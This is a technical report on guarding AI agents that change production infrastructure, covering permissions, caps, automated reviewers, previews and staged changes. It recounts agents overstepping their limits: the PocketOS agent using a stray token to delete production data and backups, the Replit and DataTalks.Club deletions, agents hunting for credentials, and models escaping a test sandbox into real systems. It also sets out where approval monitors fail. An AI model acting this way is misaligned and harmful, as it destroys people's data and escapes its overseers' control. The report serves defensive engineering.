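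Splitting a system into groups lets an agent try a change on one group before repeating it on the others. The checkout company could divide its customers into four groups, each with ten servers and a database that accepts 250 connections. Each group would normally use 200. If the agent tried action A in the first group, the second changed server would bring the total to 260, and the shortage would affect at most a quarter of the customers. The agent could also change the database in one group and compare it with the other three, which was impossible when there was only one database.

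However, the copies must be independent, which is hard for a shop. With four databases, it could sell the last pair of shoes four times unless they share a stock count, and a shared count is a single target again. The company would also need backups, upgrades and spare capacity for four databases instead of one, and would have to combine their data to report on all its customers.

A cheaper option for some systems is blue/green deployment, which keeps a second complete copy of the service ready while the first handles customers. Google's engineers note that it needs twice the resources, and that moving all the traffic at once amounts to a before-and-after comparison. It becomes a proper canary only if the traffic moves gradually. If the two copies share a database, they help with changes to the servers but not with changes to the database.

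The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter, argues that even staged configuration makes little sense for smaller companies because it is a lot of work and slows down product development. That seems too strong for a change like A. A company with forty identical servers can update one first without building anything like Snapstone. The argument is much more convincing for splitting a database, which could take a small team months and would leave each group with less traffic to measure.

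The company has to carry out its decision before an incident. Dividing a live database is itself a large change to a single target, so an agent should not attempt it during an incident to make a smaller change safer. Most small companies will do better to keep one database and make each change in steps that a person or program can check and stop.

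## Setting permissions and approvals before and during the agent's work

Nobody can review the checkout agent's three proposals before it starts work, because it hasn't come up with them yet. But an engineer can still set limits in advance, because a permission can specify a type of action, the targets the agent may change and an amount, rather than an exact change. For example, a permission could let the agent set the connection limit on each of the forty checkout servers to at most 24. Together, the servers could then open no more than 960 of the database's 1,000 connections, whatever the agent concluded.

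That permission doesn't settle whether the agent should raise the limit on a particular night. That depends on what the agent has found and on the state of the system, so a person or a program has to judge it at the time. People seem to judge poorly when requests come one after another, which makes the limits set on the agent beforehand more important. Several of those limits were missing in an accident in April 2026.

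### The deletion at PocketOS

Most of the detail about the accident at PocketOS, the car-rental platform, comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that its founder, Crane, wrote the next day. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the company's database, has confirmed the central facts.

Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent met the credential mismatch in its staging task, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it has permission, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he had no idea it could also delete volumes.

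The agent then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume and its backups within nine seconds. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

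The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In the post, Crane calls 23 April "the day before our incident" and mentions a Friday afternoon, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the post to Saturday 25 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, is dated 27 April, which is too late to be the day of the deletion.

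That entry also reports "significant data loss", which was true only at first. Railway engineer Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Leib reports that Crane confirms the restoration, and Tom's Hardware describes it as "apparently in full", but the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

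Crane and Railway still disagree about the backups and the token. Crane wrote, quoting Railway's documentation, that Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the old interface the agent called only made the backups look unavailable. Crane also wrote that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and led people towards the broadest kind.

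### Why the written rules did not prevent it

Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it replied by listing the rules it had broken. One of them, as the agent quoted it, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks the history of code, and the agent deleted the volume through a request to Railway, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion.

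Another rule told the agent never to guess, which helps only if the agent notices it is guessing. According to its reply, it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. An agent that believed this would have had little reason to stop and ask.

The reply is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it matches what led to the request. The rules failed because they were text that the model considered along with its task, and no program checked the request against them before Railway received it. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing". A declared freeze on changes had failed in a similar way in 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped live data despite the freeze (Fortune, 2025).

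A month before the accident, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described an agent that met a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It treats mistakes about blast radius, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one, as a separate problem. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. Written rules probably make such attempts rarer, but another safeguard has to stop the ones that still occur.

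### Limits that don't depend on the prompt

An agent should have its own credentials. If it uses its operator's credentials, it can do whatever the operator can, which is reportedly how Amazon's Kiro came to delete a live environment. Separate credentials also let a company see which actions the agent took and revoke its access without locking out a person. Microsoft automatically creates an identity for each of its Azure operations agents, according to its *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. At its 2026 conference, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

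Separate credentials don't help if the agent can find others. Information Age reported that when some people blamed Crane for giving his agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both sides have a point, because the agent could read his files and one of them held a powerful token. The safest arrangement is to run the agent on a machine that holds no secrets except its own. Railway now offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on disk and provides only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands and finds a stray token can still contact Railway directly.

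If the agent at PocketOS had been able to reach only credentials that worked only in staging, its staging task could not have deleted production data. For Azure's agent, Microsoft recommends starting with access to a single resource, widening it to one group of resources for production work, and granting access to a whole subscription only for development and testing. AWS suggests restricting its agent to particular resources by name or by tag, a label the customer attaches.

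This limit can fail when two environments share a resource or when a label is wrong. An agent allowed to edit tags could also bring a resource into its own scope. The limit offers little protection from the checkout agent, whose job is in production.

Limiting a token to one environment also doesn't restrict what the agent does inside that environment. Crane made his token to manage web domains, presumably including those of the live service. A token confined to the production environment could have done that job and still deleted the production volume. The narrowest stored token Abdelwahab describes is tied to a project and an environment, and he mentions no way to limit one to domain changes. Crane wants customers to be able to limit tokens by operation as well as by environment and resource.

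A cap on how many things an agent may change per hour gives engineers time to respond. Suppose the checkout company had never set the maximum of 24, but allowed the agent to change only four servers an hour. If the agent raised the limit to 50, the total would reach 920 connections in the first hour and set off the alarm at 900. The engineers would then have an hour before the next four servers took the total past 1,000. A cap also works when nobody understands the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one of the company's agents trying to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs that run together on a cluster. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt, but if it hadn't, a cap of fifty pods an hour would have contained most of the damage.

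Caps fail when one call does all the harm. The PocketOS agent deleted one volume with one request, which any cap above zero would allow. A cap should count the things affected instead of the commands, so that one command to restart forty servers counts as forty. It should also limit total changes to the servers, not changes per agent, because otherwise two agents could change twice as many. Even then, a cap of four servers an hour would let agents change all forty in ten hours, so a single night may need its own maximum. The hourly cap would also make a correct repair of all forty take ten hours, unless a person can lift it.

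The simplest limit on irreversible actions is to refuse them. The operations agents of both AWS and Microsoft refuse to delete resources, and the same rule would stop Action C. The drawback is that an agent that can't delete anything can't clean up after itself, so clutter builds up.

An agent can destroy data without a delete command. It can overwrite a file, shorten the time that backups are kept, or empty a table through the database's own login without contacting the cloud provider. Some irreversible actions also happen outside the infrastructure. Microsoft's Review setting shows approve and deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, and the agent decides by itself whether to send emails and chat messages. Microsoft offers separate controls for these messages, but the customer has to add them.

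The refusal also has to cover every route to the data. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the interface the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

Finally, credentials should expire. Crane's token was long-lived and sat in a file where an agent found it. A token that expires when its task ends leaves much less for a later agent to find. Expiry doesn't prevent harm while the token is valid, though, and no practical lifetime is short enough to stop harm done in nine seconds. Expiry makes sense for approvals too. If an engineer approves a server restart at 2:00 and the agent performs it at 2:40, a colleague may have moved the service's traffic onto that server in the meantime. An approval that expires after a few minutes would make the agent ask again.

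### What people do with approval requests

Within these limits, someone may still have to approve individual actions. The best evidence on how well that works comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent. A high rate doesn't by itself mean that users approve without looking, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. They evidently do look when they have a whole job to judge. A permission that engineers write in advance is more like a plan in this respect, so they will probably pay more attention to it than to a prompt.

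Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research company, worked on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

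These people were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts. An engineer looking at her own company's database would surely do better than 13.6 per cent. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the setting was the same throughout.

Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off Claude Code's permission prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with no permission checks.

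Approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare. If the checkout agent had to ask only about irreversible calls, which Anthropic put at about one in 125, the engineer on duty might get one question during a repair and would have a reason to read it. For Action B, the question should include the DNS record's current and new addresses, evidence that the new load balancer is responding, and how long a correction would take to reach customers.

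Microsoft advises starting its Azure agent with approvals, watching for two to four weeks, and letting it act alone on the patterns that people consistently approve. The gradual approach is sensible, but consistent approval is a poor test if people approve nearly everything. A better test would be what happened after each approved action. Stanford, for example, asks for several trouble-free runs before a change becomes standard.

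### Automated reviewers

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks commands for the user. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans since August 2026. In the test with the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89 per cent.

The tired testers would have added little to the classifier's protection. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (about 5 per cent), so using both checks would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 15 per cent), so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

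The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 29 per cent. A fast first check missed only 6.6 per cent, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless commands, or about eight or nine needless interruptions in a repair of a hundred commands. A slower second check reduces the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but lets more dangerous commands through. A company that builds its own reviewer to guard a production database might accept more interruptions than Anthropic did.

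In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. An instruction like "fix the checkout service" is even vaguer, and a lenient reviewer could take it as consent to almost anything.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic's engineers put both back in, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't check where a name came from. For example, when the agent asks to cancel a job, the classifier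 can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

A reviewer that relies on the same facts as the agent is not independent, even if it never sees the agent's reasoning. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers that share an agent's requirements, assumptions and context judge its work against the same premises. Adding more of these reviewers brings closer scrutiny but no new evidence that the premises are true. If the checkout agent classifies the storage volume as unused because the provider lists no server attached to it, a second model with the same list will reach the same conclusion, and so will ten more, because the list doesn't show the month-end job that uses the volume.

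A useful reviewer therefore needs evidence the agent did not supply, such as the provider's log of every attachment in the past year, or an answer from the team that owns the volume. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction by giving the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, its miss rate on invented attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

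Auto mode would probably have blocked the PocketOS deletion request because Crane never asked for a deletion. It would not have needed information about the volume's contents. It might have missed the search for a token, since the classifier doesn't check Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the process, which could leave an operations agent's overnight repair half done. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when the stakes for production infrastructure are high. Its own test suggests this is good advice only for companies that do few such reviews.

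### What the cloud providers' agents may do by default

AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that investigate incidents. Neither agent can change anything until the customer allows it, and after that their defaults differ. The AWS side of this comparison comes largely from Takayama (2026), who tested the feature and quotes AWS's guide to it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

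| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must a customer do before it can make changes? | Set up a role for it and switch the feature on | Grant it write permissions |
| Does it ask before each change? | Always | By default yes, but no under incident response plans and scheduled tasks |
| Will it delete resources? | No, even if a person approves | No, it sends the user to Azure's web portal |
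| Can it change permissions? | It refuses to alter permission boundaries or pass a role to another service | Microsoft lists creating a role assignment among the commands it can run |
| Which credentials does it use? | Temporary ones, valid only for the approved operation | Its own identity, or temporary access on a user's behalf if it lacks permission |

Microsoft advises using Review mode for production incidents, but Azure's incident response plans don't use it by default. If a company grants write permissions and sets up a plan without changing the mode, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Only administrators can approve actions under Review, so a company using it also has to make sure an administrator is available.

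In August 2026, AWS gave its agent the ability to make changes, but only through operations on a list that AWS maintains. Takayama found that this list can exclude a correct repair. He removed a firewall rule from a demonstration system, which made its database unreachable. The agent planned to restore the rule, and its role allowed this, but it was blocked because the operation was not on the list. The omission may well be deliberate, since opening a firewall can also expose a database to the internet. In another test, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, and the application recovered after Takayama approved the change.

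AWS's ready-made policy for the agent's role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows nearly everything outside the services that manage accounts, identities and credentials. AWS describes the role as an upper limit and says the agent never has all of these permissions at once, since each approval yields credentials for one operation. But with a limit that broad, whoever approves a request, possibly in the middle of the night, must choose among the listed operations. A customer can write a narrower role, and the checkout company should write one that allows only changes to the forty servers' settings and the one DNS record.

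AWS also introduced a successor called Ops Agent at its 2026 conference, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. Customers who move to it should check these defaults again before giving it a role.

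## Previewing a change that nobody planned

The person or automated reviewer who approves the checkout agent's request at night needs evidence that the agent did not supply. A preview, meaning any way to find out what a change would do before making it, can provide some. The agent composes its change minutes before making it, so a preview has to be quick and work on whatever the agent comes up with.

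### Five kinds of preview

The table is ordered roughly from least to most effort. The formal check comes last because someone must first describe the system and the rule precisely enough for a program to analyze them, although running the check may take only seconds.

| Preview | What it takes as input | What it reports | A failure it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry run | One command | What the system would do with the command, or whether it would accept it | A job next month needs the deleted data |
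| List of differences | The wanted configuration and the current state | Everything the change would create, alter or destroy | A valid new setting overloads something the list doesn't mention |
| Replay in a simulator | The proposed rules and a log of past requests | Past requests that would now get a different answer | A legitimate request that isn't in the log |
| Temporary copy | A backup or configuration, and the change itself | How the change behaves on the copy, including errors and duration | A fault that needs customers' traffic |
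| Formal check | A description of the system and a rule that must hold | That the rule holds in every case described, or an example that breaks it | Anything the description leaves out |

A dry run exists only if the tool's developers built one, and some dry runs check only whether the caller has permission. A script that an agent has just written usually has no dry run, which is how an agent could delete 48,218 files with an untested clean-up script. A dry run that named the volume's environment and its backups might have stopped the PocketOS agent, because the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging.

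Terraform, made by HashiCorp, produces the second kind of preview, a list of differences. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool normally reads the real resources before it makes the list. An option skips this step to save time, but the list may then be wrong. For Action A, raising the connection limit, the list would show forty servers going from 20 connections to 50. It would not include the database, because the database's own configuration doesn't change. An agent that calls the cloud provider directly gets no list, so a company that wants one has to make the agent write its changes as configuration.

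Replay suits permissions policies, which can't have a canary because each is a single target. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that retrieves the last 90 days of access logs, runs every attempt against both the current and proposed policies, and reports the differences. Results take several minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator*. Like a canary, replay uses real requests, but it affects nobody. However, if an agent removed "unused" permissions, the simulator would miss any that were last needed more than 90 days ago, such as those for a yearly job or an engineer's emergency access.

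Formal checks have a longer history in networking. Bilal and colleagues note that network operators have mature ways to check whether a change would break a connection or violate a policy. To check the rule "no route from the internet to this database", for example, a program reads the routing tables and firewall rules and works out which packets from the internet each device would pass on, and where. If none can reach the database, the rule holds for every possible packet, whereas ordinary tests try only some cases. Otherwise, the program can give an example of a packet that gets through.

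If the agent then lets a load balancer connect to the database, a check that only follows packets would still pass, because packets from the internet stop at the load balancer, which opens its own connection. An outsider's request could still reach the database. Bilal and colleagues also caution that a classical network checker can justify putting a check in front of an agent, but doesn't show that any agent has used one successfully.

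The limit on total connections that the company could build into its configuration tool is also a formal check, though a very small one.

### Why a passed preview is not proof

Krentsel and colleagues explain why even a perfect check can approve a bad change. Their paper is about software that agents write, but the argument carries over to infrastructure. An evaluator E accepts an implementation P if P meets the stated requirements R under a model M of the environment:

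E(P, R, M) = pass

In the checkout case, P is the agent's change and E is the preview. The formula leaves out I, the paper's symbol for intent, meaning what people actually want, and W, the real world in which the change will take effect. A pass therefore can't rule out a mismatch between R and I, which the paper calls the requirement gap, or between M and W, which it calls the model gap.

Action C, deleting the storage volume, can fall into the requirement gap. If the written rule is to delete only volumes not attached to a server, the deletion passes. People also wanted the agent to keep any data that someone needs, but no one wrote that down. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people can judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. An approver who reads "deletes 400 gigabytes, last written nine days ago" is therefore more likely to object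 than one who reads that the action complies with the rule on unused volumes.

The model gap can affect even simple arithmetic. The cap of 24 connections per server keeps the total at 960 only if no other program connects to the database. If a reporting tool holds another 50 connections, the total can reach 1,010. Adding the reporting tool to the model would not help with C, where the problem is a missing requirement.

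A formal proof closes a third gap, between what the evaluator tests and everything that R and M cover, but not the other two. According to the paper, people can close those two for a narrow enough claim, such as that a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly, but not in general for a system that keeps changing. Even a correct preview can become wrong later. The paper's example is a program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it too little memory.

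Another problem is that the agent may have helped set up the preview. Krentsel and colleagues use "hallucination" for cases where an agent acts on a requirement or a fact about the environment that it made up. An agent that wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging could build its test on the same belief, and the test would pass.

The paper suggests running cheap evaluators first and realistic ones only on the changes that pass. If nobody is available to settle what the requirements mean, it suggests limiting the agent to reversible actions, so C would again wait until morning.

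### When the system changes after the preview

A correct preview can also go out of date. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerabilities, in which an agent reads the state of something in one step and relies on it in a later one, while an attacker or another process changes it in between. The study manually reviewed an existing set of agent tasks and marked a task as vulnerable if an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it was unchanged. It excluded tasks that need only one call, which would rule out hardly any infrastructure repairs because the agent investigates before it acts.

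Little research has examined this for agents so far. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers in the category, one of which showed that the problem is common in ten open-source browser agents.

Ordinary automation has the same weakness. In October 2025, an outage of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, began with its DNS records. Programs called Enactors applied plans for those records, and each one checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied. While one unusually slow Enactor was working, another applied a newer plan. When the slow Enactor reached the record for the service's regional address, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with the old one.

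The remedy is to carry out exactly the plan that someone previewed, and to refuse to run it if the starting state has changed. Terraform supports both. By default, its apply command computes a new plan, which may differ from the one a reviewer read earlier. But if a user saves a plan to a file and applies that file, Terraform performs only the operations in it.

Terraform detects a changed starting state by using its state file, the record of the resources it manages. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each version of the file has a serial number, which rises with every new version, and a "lineage", which stays the same across versions. A saved plan contains both values, and Terraform stops with an error if either differs from the current state file when someone applies the plan. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends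 allowing only one plan to wait for approval at a time, because applying one invalidates the others.

These numbers describe Terraform's record, though, and the infrastructure can change without that record changing. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* has the reader save a plan that adds a file to a storage bucket, delete the bucket by hand, and then apply the plan. Terraform tries to add the file, and AWS returns an error because the bucket is gone. This is harmless only because the planned action has become impossible. Suppose instead that the plan deletes the volume from Action C, and between preview and approval the month-end job attaches the volume, writes its results and detaches it again. The deletion is still possible, so Terraform would delete the volume along with the new results.

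HashiCorp advises making sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. An agent that can also call the cloud provider directly breaks that condition, possibly for Terraform plans it made itself.

Saved plans have another trap for agents. Terraform treats the act of passing it a saved plan as the approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, and doesn't ask again. An agent that may both save a plan and apply it can therefore delete a database without anyone seeing a prompt. It is safer to give the agent read-only credentials for making plans and let a separate program apply the files that someone has approved. (The plan file can also contain passwords in clear text, so it shouldn't sit where other agents can read it.)

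Some changes never go through Terraform, but the agent can often build the condition into the request. For Action B, it could ask the DNS provider to set the new load balancer's address only if the record still holds the old one. If a colleague has already changed the record, the request fails. This only works if the provider compares and writes in a single operation. Otherwise the record could change between the two steps, as it did with the slow Enactor.

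Refusals slow the work down. Kansberry asked because two workflows running at once had produced the "stale" error although, as far as Kansberry could tell, nothing had changed. If three engineers and an agent are all working on the failing checkout service, the agent may have to redo its plan repeatedly, and the company may do better to pause everyone else's changes for a few minutes.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

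Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the course platform's production database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev gives the fullest account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and he added details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

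Grigorev wanted to put a new website on AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He was using a new laptop and had left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that record of existing resources, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration. He expected five or six new resources, but the plan contained about a hundred. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was already applying the plan when he noticed. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates of his infrastructure.

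He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and, according to the interview, to show him the list first. It is unclear from either account whether he got one. While the agent was deleting, he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then suggested running Terraform's destroy command, since this would be simpler than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev hadn't noticed the replacement, so he thought this sounded reasonable and let it run. The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers.

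Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the correct record was restored. If the command had used the new laptop's record, it would have removed only resources created that evening.

Terraform almost certainly produced a preview, but apparently nobody read it in time. Its destroy command first makes a plan listing everything it will remove, then normally waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait, so Terraform would have listed the production database and immediately started deleting. Neither account mentions anyone reading that list. Grigorev noticed the hundred resources in the earlier plan only once the agent was carrying it out.

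A saved destroy plan would have helped only if the agent had saved it before the old state file arrived. The lineage would then not have matched, and Terraform would have rejected the plan. If the agent had saved the plan afterwards, everything would have matched, and Terraform would have destroyed the platform. The only protection then would have been a reader who recognised the production database in the plan, or a program that rejects any plan to delete a database. Grigorev has since added something close to such a program by turning on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.

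As far as Grigorev could see in his account, deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that only they could see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had not known that AWS keeps such copies. To get a quick reply, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill.

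Grigorev's agents no longer run Terraform commands. He generates each plan, reads it and runs the commands himself. That rule is sensible for one person with a small site, but a company that wants repairs at night would need someone on duty to read the plans.

### How far a copy can replace a canary

Grigorev also built a nightly process to prove that his backups can be restored, and an agent could use the restored copy to try out database changes. One program restores the latest backup into a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and another runs a simple query to check that the database works. The copy is then stopped, so he pays only for its storage, and the previous night's copy is deleted.

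A copy like this is good at finding faults that depend on the data. For example, if an agent tries to make the postcode compulsory for every order, the change will fail on the copy when any old order lacks one. The copy also shows roughly how long the change will take. For a single main database, this may be the best evidence available beforehand.

A full copy of the checkout service has no customers, so if the agent tried Action A there, the forty servers would open few connections and the shortage would not appear. Krentsel and colleagues list a partial solution, shadow deployment, which sends the new version a duplicate of real traffic without affecting users. Shadowing a checkout service takes care, because every duplicate order has to go to the copied database and must not reach the bank.

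The copy therefore needs a stand-in for the card-payment provider. One of the paper's examples of a model gap is a stand-in that ignores the provider's rate limit, which caps how many requests it accepts in a given time. A change that makes the servers retry failed payments more often could work on the copy and then hit that limit in production.

The separation from real systems can also fail. Krentsel and colleagues recount Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. In three of them, Claude models got onto the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the production systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. An agent that has been told it is working on a copy will presumably try things it would otherwise avoid, so someone should first test whether the copy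 can reach production.

Scale is the other weakness, because a full copy costs about as much to run as the original. A cheaper copy might have four servers instead of 40. If its database still accepts 1,000 connections, four servers with 50 each would open at most 200, and Action A would pass even under heavy load. The fault would appear if the copy's database accepted only 100, but anyone who thought to lower that limit already suspects the problem and could simply multiply 40 servers by 50 connections.

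Testing on a copy can find mistakes in the change itself and in how it treats the data, but it doesn't reliably show how the change will behave under load or with other companies' systems. If the change passes on the copy, it is reasonable to apply it to a single target, provided someone can still reverse it. For Action B a copy adds little, and the agent would learn more by sending a few test requests straight to the new load balancer's address. For Action C a copy would be misleading. Deleting the copied volume would succeed without any visible problem, because the month-end job doesn't run there.

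## Applying a one-off change in steps that can be checked and stopped

The agent can't try Action B, which points the DNS record at another load balancer, on part of a fleet first, but it can make the change in small steps over time. After each step, it checks the service and continues only if the check passes. A fault may still reach every customer, but the agent has a chance to find it while it can still undo the change.

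### Small steps, with the reversible ones first

Suppose the agent finds that the database stores order dates as text, which makes one query so slow that checkouts time out. Converting the column in place would be a single step, and undoing it might mean restoring a backup. Engineers often split such a change:

1. Add a new column beside the old one.
2. Make the service write each new order's date to both columns.
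3. Copy the dates of older orders into the new column.
4. Make the service read dates from the new column.
5. Delete the old column.

The agent can reverse any of steps 1 to 4 because the old column still holds every date. Only step 5 destroys anything, and by then the service has been running on the new column for a while. Like Action C, step 5 can wait for an engineer. Irreversible steps belong at the end so that the agent can still go back if an earlier check fails.

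The order of the reversible steps matters too. If the agent did step 4 before step 3, older orders would have no date for a time. Bilal and colleagues express the requirement for networks as a condition that must hold throughout a change:

∀t ∈ [0, T]: I(x_t) = 1

Here x_t is the state of the system at time t, T is the time when the change is complete, and I equals 1 when every required property holds, such as every order having a date. They conclude that an agent should treat applying a change as a protocol rather than a single tool call.

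If the change adjusts a number, the agent can make it in small increments. It could raise the database's own limit from 1,000 connections to 1,050, then check the database's memory before raising the limit further. Action C, deleting the storage volume, can't be done in increments because it is a single command.

Bilal and colleagues also propose a procedure in which every write has to pass its own check, so that one approval doesn't cover a whole plan. The agent must stop and either hand over to a person or roll back when it runs out of its allowance of time or tool calls, when required evidence is missing, or when its observations keep contradicting each other. None of the studies they survey tested this procedure. They also point out that an agent may never stop if it keeps producing the same plan without using up any allowance. A cap on attempts prevents this. For example, after two failed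 tries at the same step, the agent has to call the engineer on duty.

### Where an agent can stop without doing harm

An agent may stop between any two steps because it crashes, an engineer halts it, or its own safety system ends the process, as Claude Code's does after repeated blocked actions when no user is present. Each step should therefore leave the service able to run until morning. The column change meets this test, since stopping after any step leaves at most an extra column.

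*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven points in an agent's loop where an outside system could step in, from forming a plan to writing an audit record. The important one here is the "action commit", when a tool call leaves the agent's system and takes effect elsewhere. The outside system can block the call until then, but afterwards somebody has to undo its effects.

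An agent should therefore finish any waiting before it commits a change. If an engineer must approve the new DNS address, the agent should ask her before it changes anything, because she may take twenty minutes to answer.

Tallam also says that, at the commit, the surrounding system should save the content of the call, a record of the state before it, and an idempotency token. The token is a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Suppose the agent asks for four more servers and loses its connection before the reply arrives. A restarted agent can't tell whether the request succeeded. If it asks again, the company may get eight new servers, but if both requests carry the same token, the provider can ignore the second one. Wording the request as a final state also helps, because an agent can safely repeat "set the limit to 24" but not "raise the limit by 4".

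Tallam built and measured only the component that makes the decisions, and leaves a trial with live agents to later work.

### The reversal timer in network engineering

Network engineers have long made one-off changes to single devices, often remotely. An engineer usually reaches a remote router through the network it serves, so a mistake can cut her off from the device she needs to correct. To guard against this, engineers use a reversal timer, which runs independently of the person or agent making the change and undoes the change unless someone or something confirms it in time.

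On routers from Juniper Networks, the command is "commit confirmed". Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the version for programs, and Juniper Networks describes the typed command in its manuals. Both work in the same way:

1. The engineer edits the candidate configuration, a draft that the router keeps apart from the configuration it is running.
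2. She commits the draft provisionally. If the router finds no errors in it, the router starts using it and starts a timer, set to ten minutes by default.
3. She tests whether traffic flows and whether she can still log in.
4. If everything works, she commits again. The router cancels the timer and keeps the new configuration.
5. If no second commit arrives in time, the router returns to the previous configuration on its own.

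The "netplan try" command does the same for network settings on Linux machines. According to Netplan, it waits 120 seconds by default for the user to confirm by hand or have a program send a signal. Some network settings take over a minute to settle, so a much shorter wait could reverse a good change. The proposal to add the command, Launchpad's *[FFE] 'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, explains that the prompt is there to check that the user still has access to the machine.

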